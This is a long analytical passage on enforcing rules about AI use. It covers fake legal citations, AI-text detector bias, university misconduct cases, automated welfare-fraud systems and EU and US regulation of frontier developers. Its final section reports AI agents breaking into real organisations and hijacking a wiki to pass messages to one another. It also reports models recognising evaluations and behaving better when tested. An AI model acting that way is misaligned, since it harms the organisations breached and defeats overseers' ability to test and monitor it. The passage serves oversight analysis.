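Courts can also distinguish between people who share responsibility for a document. In Delaware, a judge found three lawyers at fault for a brief that cited invented legal authorities but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. ICML did not assess co-authors individually in this way. But some court sanctions can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings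 Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed "case-terminating sanctions" on a lawyer, a penalty that can make the client lose the case.

### Why did the cases keep coming?

*Mata v. Avianca* made headlines in 2023, and the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, an assumption he called naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026.

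Few of these lawyers can have weighed the gain from a fake citation against the fine. Most probably didn't know that the citation was fake, and what they decided was whether to check it. Let q be a lawyer's own estimate of the chance that a draft contains an invented case, d the chance that someone notices, f the cost of being caught and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile for the lawyer if

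q × d × f > c

Suppose that checking costs $300 of the lawyer's time, that someone notices 80% of invented cases, and that getting caught costs $3,000. The lawyer has a financial reason to check only if q is above 12.5%. A lawyer who trusts the software and puts q at 1% won't check unless f exceeds $37,500. One who thinks that the software never invents cases won't check whatever the penalty is. (Lawyers also risk their reputations and clients, so the true cost of being caught is usually well above the fine.)

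That trust is often misplaced. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 study found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Not all of these errors are invented cases, but products sold to lawyers appear in Charlotin's database alongside ChatGPT. Warning lawyers about these error rates might therefore prevent more false citations than raising fines would.

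The growth in cases doesn't prove that penalties failed. If lawyers file ten times as many AI-assisted documents with half as many invented citations in each, the total still rises fivefold. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, so they may now find ones that would have gone unnoticed in 2023. And penalties against lawyers have little influence on people who represent themselves, many of whom go to court only once.

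### Did punishment reduce AI use?

To measure deterrence, a researcher needs to know how much people would have used AI without the threat of punishment. Researchers can't learn this from the court database, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted or how many false citations go unnoticed. A rejected paper is evidence that the threat failed to stop one violator, but it doesn't show how many other people were deterred.

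ICML's experiment comes closest to measuring deterrence. Kim and colleagues took reviewers who would accept either policy and randomly assigned some of them to the stricter Policy A or to Policy B, then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram. It labelled 48.2% of the Policy A reviews as human-written, compared with 35.4% under Policy B. Policy A therefore seems to have reduced AI use, although about half of the reviews under it still appeared to contain AI text. But everyone under Policy A had made a promise and faced a penalty for breaking it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the promise from that of the penalty. ICML could have separated them by telling only a random half of these reviewers about the hidden phrases.

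The same experiment raises doubts about how much the ban achieved. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers it had randomly moved to Policy A and 26.5% of those it left under Policy B, a difference well within chance, and the average scores were almost identical. The difference might have been larger if every reviewer had complied, and authors may object to reviewers uploading their unpublished work even if the decision stays the same. Still, a conference that rejects 497 papers to enforce a rule should have some evidence of the harm the rule prevents.

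At NeurIPS, the share of position papers scoring at least 50% on Pangram rose from 28.5% in 2025 to 70.5% in 2026, the year the chairs introduced their rule. In a separate track for datasets and evaluations, it rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. These increases of 42 and 38 percentage points don't suggest that the rule held AI use down. But the tracks attract different papers, and the chairs hadn't yet rejected anyone under the rule when authors submitted their work. The 2027 submissions will be a better test of the penalties, if the chairs can allow for authors who respond by disguising AI text instead of writing their own.

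Courts could run a cleaner test, because checking citations can find invented cases even when the style of a brief has been disguised. A group of courts could check the citations in a random sample of filings, announce a standard penalty in half the courts, and repeat the check a year later.

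## Who bears the false accusations, and what are they owed?

A detector's average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. In a 2023 test, common detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native English writers as AI-written. The best current tools show little or no gap on text written without AI, but some weaker tools still show one, and the gap may return when non-native authors have an AI polish their English. People who are wrongly accused need a fair chance to clear their names, and two American court decisions from early 2026 show how much that chance depends on a university's procedures.

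### Non-native writers of English

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, and far fewer essays by American schoolchildren. The non-native writers used a narrower range of words, which made their text more predictable, and many detectors at the time used predictability to identify AI text. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share wrongly flagged fell to about 12%.

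The study was small, and it compared exam answers with ordinary school essays. A timed exam answer may look formulaic whoever wrote it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), which examines detection in Russian, suggests that a gap between groups may come partly from the conditions in which each group usually writes.

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025), Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues tested 16 publicly available detectors on a much larger set of 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, some of whom were still learning English. Ten detectors were significantly more likely to misjudge English learners' essays as AI-written and two were less likely, but only four showed an effect the researchers considered meaningful in size. One of those four scored English learners' essays 0.18 higher on average. For the most accurate detector, the difference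 was 0.001.

Six of the 16 detectors, including the one with the 0.18 gap, ranked essays worse than chance, so a sensible institution would not use them anyway. But the regression held the predictability of the text constant, which hides part of the problem if English learners get higher scores because their writing is predictable.

Tests of commercial detectors have found smaller gaps. Pangram compared its own detector with Turnitin's on essays of more than 300 words. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three other detectors on 72 abstracts published by 2021, half from authors in English-speaking countries and half from authors elsewhere.

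| Detector | Native writers wrongly flagged | Non-native writers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Turnitin | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| ZeroGPT | 7 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| DetectGPT | 10 of 36 | 13 of 36 |

The first two rows come from a vendor with an interest in the result, and the other three from samples too small to reveal a modest gap. Still, the results fit the conclusion of *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) that a carefully built detector need not be biased against non-native writers. Short texts may be an exception, since Turnitin has reported a significant gap only for texts below its 300-word minimum.

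Non-native style also may not always raise a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* found that after native-speaking editors corrected manuscripts from before ChatGPT, one detector's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 25% to 32%. Whether paying for editing reduced an author's risk of a false accusation would have depended on the detector.

AI-polished text is a bigger worry than unaided writing. Pratama had two language models improve the readability of each abstract. GPTZero, which had made no mistakes on the originals, rated 25% of the polished abstracts by non-native authors as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of those by native authors. The models may have changed more of the non-native authors' wording. The statistical test treated two polished versions of one abstract as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Non-native authors are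 also more likely to use AI to polish their writing, and Karr and colleagues see an added risk for English learners who use it to translate. A journal that permits polishing but relies on a detector could therefore penalise non-native authors more often, even if the detector treats everyone's unaided writing alike.

### Autistic and disabled writers

Some autistic students believe that detectors mistake their writing style for AI's. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports the only sizeable test. The researchers ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. Posts from the autism forums were shorter, so the researchers repeated the test on 300-word extracts and found rates of 1.7% and 1.2%.

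The detector flagged about five more posts per 1,000 from autism forums than from the others. The cause is unknown, because the posts from autism forums were no more predictable than the others. Forum membership is also a rough proxy for autism, and topics differed between the groups. The result is weak evidence of how current detectors perform, or even of how this one performs on other material. The RoBERTa detector in *Style as a Confound*, which appears to be the same model, flagged 93% of the original academic manuscripts.

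Evidence about other disabilities is more limited. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tests four open detectors on essays that include some by disabled students, but reports precision and recall in a form that can't be converted into false positive rates.

Accusations come from teachers as well as software. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI, and Black teenagers reported this about twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Yet most detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested were less likely to misjudge essays by Black students. If the survey reflects a real difference, teachers' suspicions may explain more of it than detectors do. Hiding students' names during the first review would be a simple precaution.

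### Why measures of fairness conflict

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of compliers in two courses. In course A, 20% of students break the rule, and in course B, 5% do. A flag means a 96% probability of guilt in A but only 83% in B. Flagged students in B can object that the university is penalising them on a weaker case. The university could raise the threshold in B until a flag there also means 96%. In the bell-curve model from the first section, this would be the result:

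| Course | Violators | Detection rate | False positive rate | Probability of guilt given a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 1% | 96% |
| B, same threshold | 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| B, higher threshold | 5% | 76% | 0.18% | 96% |

Honest students in A can now object. They are more than five times as likely as honest students in B to be wrongly flagged, only because more of their classmates cheat.

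Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that no choice of thresholds avoids this conflict. If P is the probability of guilt given a flag, rearranging Bayes' rule gives

α = b/(1 − b) × (1 − P)/P × (1 − β)

If two groups have the same P and the same miss rate β but different base rates b, their false positive rates α must differ. The exception is a detector with no false positives, because P is then 100% at any base rate. ICML's hidden phrases came close to this, and with evidence that good, the conflict between equal P and equal error rates almost disappears.

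Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, also published in 2017. They asked for three things: that a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of guilt in every group, that compliers should have the same average score in every group, and that violators should too. Call those two averages x and y. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

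b = by + (1 − b)x, and so x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b)

If x and y are the same in two groups, b must also be the same. The only exception is a perfect score, with x = 0 and y = 1. Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, and the tool's maker replied that a given score meant the same risk for everyone.

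*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) presents a similar impossibility result for AI-text detectors, in which the detector bases its decision on the same trait that puts some writers at a disadvantage. Such theorems prove that a gap must exist under certain conditions, but not that it is large, and Pangram's figures suggest that it can be tiny.

When the outcome is a penalty, equal error rates across groups matter more than an equal probability of guilt among the accused. Equal error rates give every honest student the same risk of being wrongly penalized and the same reason to obey the rules, whatever her classmates do.

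Equal rates of false accusation are not enough for fairness, because a university could equalise them by wrongly flagging more native speakers, which would help nobody. The same penalty can also harm some students more than others, since an expelled international student may have to leave the country.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi, a private university in New York, belonged to a support programme for autistic students. In November 2024 he submitted a history essay after getting help from one of the programme's tutors. His professor gave it zero and reported him for using AI.

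In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), records that Turnitin gave Newby's essay an AI score of 100%. According to the professor, Newby denied that AI had written it but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own, and both reported 0%. These results were weak evidence of innocence. ZeroGPT missed 45% of AI-written abstracts in Pratama's test, so a clean result from it was less than twice as likely for human text as for AI text.

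Adelphi's academic integrity officer declared Newby responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later, saying a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient. The workshop was a mild penalty, but the family learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

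Marber annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to expunge it. She held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation, leaving the decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, which its own code of conduct guaranteed, and had failed to consider his detector results. His appeal went to the officer who had made the original decision, so it was not a real appeal.

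The ruling is narrower than much of the publicity implied. CBS News reported that the court found Newby had not used AI, but Marber made no such finding. She also didn't rule on Turnitin's accuracy. She had to decide whether a private university had acted rationally and followed its own rules, so a university with different rules might win on similar facts. New York's Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name, so other judges need not follow its ruling. The order also doesn't grant Newby the tuition refund he asked for.

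### A case the university won

Five days after Marber's decision, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*). Four graders suspected that Yang had used AI in an exam that prohibited it, and one of them ran the questions through an AI program and saw similarities to his answers. Yang submitted a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing, where he had an advocate and could cross-examine witnesses. The panel unanimously found that he had more likely than not used AI. It gave irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony as its reasons, and did not rely on a detector.

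Yang complained of time limits, biased graders and late access to some of the AI-generated evidence. The court replied that he had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months and had received a full hearing.

The university's procedure was much better than Adelphi's, but its evidence was not necessarily more accurate. The panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. The three expert annotators whom Stowe and colleagues tested did no better than chance at this, with accuracies of 45% to 53%. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a test in which five people who used language models daily made only one mistake on 300 articles. Nobody had measured how accurate Yang's graders were. "More likely than not" was also a low standard of proof for such a severe penalty.

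### What fair procedure requires

The main elements of a fair procedure follow from the ways detection fails. An accused person often knows things the enforcer doesn't, such as who else used an account or how many drafts an essay went through. She can supply that information only if the enforcer tells her which rule she is accused of breaking and by what specific act.

She also needs access to the evidence. A student told only that "the software flagged you" can't check whether the instructor pasted in the essay question, used a version with known faults or chose a threshold that counts "mixed" text as AI-written. Law firms now give universities similar advice. Steptoe recommends that they let students challenge a detector's reliability and treat its result as a lead rather than as proof.

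An independent decision-maker matters because people who review their own decisions tend to repeat their errors. Similarly, a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) notes that private schools in California must give students notice and a chance to respond. For serious misconduct, it also recommends an appeal to someone who was not involved in the first decision.

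Wrongly accused people must also be able to use the appeal process. Suppose the detector from the first section checks 10,000 students, 100 of whom cheat. It flags 90 cheats and 99 honest students. Suppose also that an appeal clears 80% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty. If everyone flagged appeals, 81 cheats and about 20 honest students remain, and the share of flagged students who cheated rises from 48% to 80%. If only 4% appeal, close to the share of banned Anthropic users who do, the process clears about three honest students. A short deadline, a hidden form or a fear of harsher treatment can therefore make a good appeal process almost useless by discouraging or preventing appeals.

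A full hearing for every refused chatbot request is too expensive. A company can reasonably offer a quick second review of a warning and reserve hearings for penalties that could take away someone's degree or livelihood.

### Automated accusation at scale

Two government benefit systems show what happens when people are accused without adequate procedures for checking the accusations. Neither system used a language model, but both treated weak statistical evidence as proof and left the accused to disprove the accusation.

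Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, sometimes after spreading a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. It sent questionnaires to claimants, often through online accounts they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the agency collected it by seizing wages and tax refunds.

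The state later reviewed the decisions and found that 85% of the roughly 40,000 made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 that also involved a person. These are shares of accusations, not false positive rates, but the 44% error rate shows that a human check may add little when staff start from the computer's conclusion. Michigan refunded about $21 million and, in 2022, agreed to a further $20 million settlement after its Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages.

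Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, compared the income welfare recipients reported with a fortnightly average of their annual income from tax records. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging assigned her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the scheme counted A$13,000 as income she had hidden. To clear herself, she might need payslips from years earlier. Repeating the calculation would not have exposed the mistake, because the method itself was wrong.

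In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people without a lawful basis, and had collected about A$751 million. The government returned the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in a class action. A royal commission later heard from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Most people had paid the debts claimed from them, which suggests that a lack of appeals is poor evidence of guilt.

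### Is it ever right to risk penalising the innocent?

The economic models in earlier sections count a wrongful penalty as one harm among several, so the best policy is the one with the least total harm from violations, wrongful penalties and enforcement. That total can include harms that a court would ignore, such as the fear of being falsely accused. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) finds this fear among many students on Reddit who have not yet been accused.

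In 1957 the philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who can prevent deadly riots by framing an innocent man. If only total harm matters, the sheriff should do it. Two years earlier, John Rawls had suggested judging the institution rather than the single act, because nobody could trust a legal system whose officials secretly framed people. But that answer doesn't help an honest student whose university openly adopts an error-prone detector. The policy may still reduce total harm, even though she bears the loss and others get the benefit.

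On a second view, penalising an innocent person is a wrong that no benefit to others can excuse. This explains why an institution owes that person something even if it chose the best available policy. Taken literally, the view would rule out all penalties, since every system makes mistakes. Its defenders distinguish between penalising someone known to be innocent and accepting a small risk of error. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1985 that people have no right to the most accurate trial possible, but do have a right to procedures that give proper weight to the moral harm of a wrongful conviction.

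That distinction weakens when enforcement is automated. An institution can estimate in advance how many innocent people it will penalise, though it can't tell which ones. Anh Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* describes such a calculation by Vanderbilt University. At a false positive rate of 1%, Turnitin would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt had checked in a year, and the university switched it off.

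On a third view, a wrongful penalty is like a road accident. People may expose one another to the risk if everyone benefits from the activity, the risk is small and evenly shared, and victims are compensated. This is the most promising basis for enforcing AI rules, because it allows some errors but sets conditions on them. But a writer whose natural style often triggers the detector bears more risk than others, and she bears it again with every essay. An institution that learns of this should stop using style as evidence against her and rely on drafts or supervised work. A deeper problem is that money can't restore a reputation or a life.

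### The case for compensation

At a minimum, an institution that reverses a penalty should clear the person's record, return any money it took and tell everyone who heard the accusation that the penalty was reversed. Some losses can't be undone, such as a missed graduation or a co-author's rejected paper, and for those the institution can only pay compensation. It is fairer to spread that cost among everyone who benefits from the rule than to leave it with one unlucky person. Having to pay would also give the institution a financial reason to check more carefully.

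The difficulty is that some violators win appeals too. Suppose everyone who wins an appeal receives a payment k on top of a refund. Let q be the chance that a wrongly penalised complier wins and r the chance that a penalised violator does. The payment is worth αqk on average to a complier and (1 − β)rk to a violator, so it strengthens deterrence only if

q/r > (1 − β)/α

If a detector catches 90% of violators and falsely flags 1% of compliers, paying people who win their appeals strengthens deterrence only if an accused complier is more than 90 times as likely to win as an accused violator. An appeal that clears 80% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty makes compliers only 8 times as likely to win, so the payments weaken deterrence. The loss is small if the payment is small compared with the penalty, but large payments for every successful appeal could make violation more attractive.

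Requiring proof of innocence would avoid most of this problem, but few people could provide it. Newby would have received nothing, because Marber never decided whether Newby had used AI. An institution that has to pay for every reversal also has a reason to reject appeals, so someone outside the institution should decide them. Payments for breaches of procedure are easier to administer, because a court can establish that a university denied a student an adviser without knowing who wrote the essay. The university can also avoid paying by following its own rules.

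## Can a regulator tell whether a frontier AI developer is complying?

A regulator can easily check whether a frontier developer has published a document or answered a question on time. Checking whether the developer has properly assessed the risks of its models is much harder, because most of the evidence comes from the developer, and even careful tests can miss rare or well-hidden problems. Regulators have had little practice. By early December 2026, the European Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing formal investigations of two.

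### The laws and their penalties

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The most advanced models may also pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Providers of these models must also test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the models secure, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

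These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can impose the same fine for a misleading answer or for refusing access to a model, so a company can't escape a penalty simply by withholding the evidence.

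In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which is similar to California's SB 53. Under the terms she announced, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
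| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |

### Enforcement so far

The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office, which sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

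The EU has since looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests in the summer, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on such incidents, according to the European Commission. The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

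Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The Commission had therefore not made a finding against OpenAI or Anthropic, or fined either company.

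It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of their models as well as from their release and use. On that wording, the Commission could plausibly object to how a company develops a model that it later sells, but it would have a weaker case over a model that the company never releases. More evidence about the breach wouldn't settle this question, because it is about the scope of the law.

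### Estimating training compute

A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the developer can estimate the total from its hardware or the model's design, as long as the estimate stays within the 30% margin of error.

An estimate from hardware multiplies four numbers:

operations = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × utilisation

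Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation and 0.91 × 10^25 at 35%. A small, honest mistake about utilisation would therefore put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

If every estimate is within 30% of the truth, such mistakes are possible only for models trained with about 0.77 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^25 operations. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 would still estimate at least 3.5 × 10^25, so the error margin hardly matters for the largest developers, whose models are far above the threshold.

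A developer that underestimates within the margin also has a good defence against a fine, because the Commission would have to prove intent or negligence. The guidelines that set the margin are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. In effect, the EU tolerates some misses near the threshold to avoid penalising companies for honest measurement errors. An error margin does not help a regulator find a developer that hides an entire training run.

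### Following one's own framework

Under SB 53, a company is judged against the safety framework it wrote for itself. A regulator can err by reading a promise in that framework more strictly than the company reasonably meant it, or by accepting a convenient reading that the company adopted only after breaking the promise.

The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex involved both risks, because the watchdog and OpenAI read the same framework differently. Unless the Attorney General takes such a dispute to court, a watchdog can't prove a violation and an innocent developer can't clear its name.

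Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write clearly, but also to promise less, because a framework with few commitments is easy to comply with. The regulator might then find fewer violations even though safety had not improved.

Whether a safeguard applies can depend on how its threshold is worded. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research that is met if the company either observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. If the policy had mentioned only observed progress, the company could have concluded from the same facts that it had not yet met the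 threshold.

### Assessing risk adequately

A careful risk assessment can still miss a danger. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer that runs 1,000 realistic tests has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks, it will cause harm about 100 times.

Tests are even less informative if the model can recognise them and behaves better when it does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, described more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no harmful behaviour, but the model recognises a share s of the tests and always behaves well in those. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harm in real use is then about 3/(3,000 × (1 − s)), by the rule for tests with no errors.

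| Share of tests recognised | Highest plausible rate of harm in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No useful bound |

The developer usually doesn't know s, so it doesn't know which row applies. Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks a test is a game may attack a simulated company even though it would refuse to attack a real one. But this isn't always reassuring, because a model can mistake a real company for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its models broke into real organisations after the company had told them they were in a simulation. The models discounted evidence that the organisations were real.

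A developer can have a serious incident even if it assessed risk adequately. Suppose that one developer in five assesses risk inadequately, and that these developers have a 30% chance of a serious incident each year, compared with 10% for the rest. After an incident, the probability that the developer's assessment was inadequate rises from 20% to 43%. After a year without one, it falls only to 16%. On these assumptions, an incident is a good reason to investigate but poor grounds for a fine, and a year without one is only weak evidence that the assessment was adequate.

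### Reporting incidents

A developer that looks hard for incidents may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. One notices eight and reports them all, and the other notices two and reports both. A regulator that judged them by the number of reports would investigate the more careful company.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found them, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they disclosed it. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, but the Commission won't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't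 judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. The code requires companies to report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. The wiki agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. A company could reasonably claim that it had no fixed deadline for reporting such an incident, even though the incident may be an early warning of something worse.

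Even when a duty is clear, reporting has to be worth the company's while. Let R be what a report costs the company through investigations and bad publicity, d the chance that somebody discovers an unreported incident, and f the fine for concealing it. If discovery brings both the fine and the cost R, the company gains by reporting only when

d(f + R) > R, or f > R(1 − d)/d

If reporting an incident costs a developer €20 million and outsiders discover a tenth of concealed incidents, the fine for concealment must exceed €180 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. California's $1 million maximum is far too small to do this alone. A regulator can also strengthen the incentive to report by lowering the cost of reporting, for example by not treating every report as an admission of fault.

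### Where the evidence comes from

Company documents are a regulator's cheapest source of evidence about compliance. They can describe tests and decisions that no outsider saw, but the company chooses what to include. An information request gives the company less choice because the regulator asks the questions. A company that replies carelessly risks a fine, even if its conduct was otherwise lawful.

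A regulator with direct access to a model can run its own tests. Before August 2026, the European Commission depended on companies to volunteer access, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now require access, which under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) can include a model's source code and weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. It can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, or more. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Switching off the logs makes it harder for a company to prepare its model for the regulator's tests, although the model might still detect that it is being tested.

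The Commission may lack the people to use these powers fully. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Agence Europe reported on its capacity, and the office was hiring another 38 people by the end of July, according to Fortune (2026). Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The Commission must consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This protects against biased findings but could exclude some of the people who know the models best.

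Whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out of its documents. Employees, contractors and shareholders can report anonymously through the AI Office's confidential tool (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), although anonymous tips are harder to follow up. An employee may know that one team skipped a test but not that another team ran it later, so a regulator should use the tip to decide which records to request. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, so a tip from someone who has already left the company can still be useful.

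Public allegations can alert a regulator to possible violations without using its own resources. Outsiders uncovered the wiki incident by investigating. But outsiders can see only what is public, so they can notice that a company released a model without a promised safeguard but may not know that it had privately put an equivalent one in place.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published several reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 that give a rare view of what an outside auditor can learn. Its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals the developer did not intend.

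METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These two judgments are compatible. Suppose an auditor is 85% sure that a developer's models are safe. On that evidence, a regulator required to prove the models dangerous would lose, and so would a developer required to prove them safe with 99% confidence. The AI Act places part of the burden on each side. The Commission must establish a violation before it can fine a provider, but a provider that follows neither the code of practice nor an official standard must show that it complies in some other adequate way.

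METR's agreement could also go out of date quickly. If the models were low-risk mainly because they were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, the argument weakens with each more capable model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

METR saw examples that were left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR also used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

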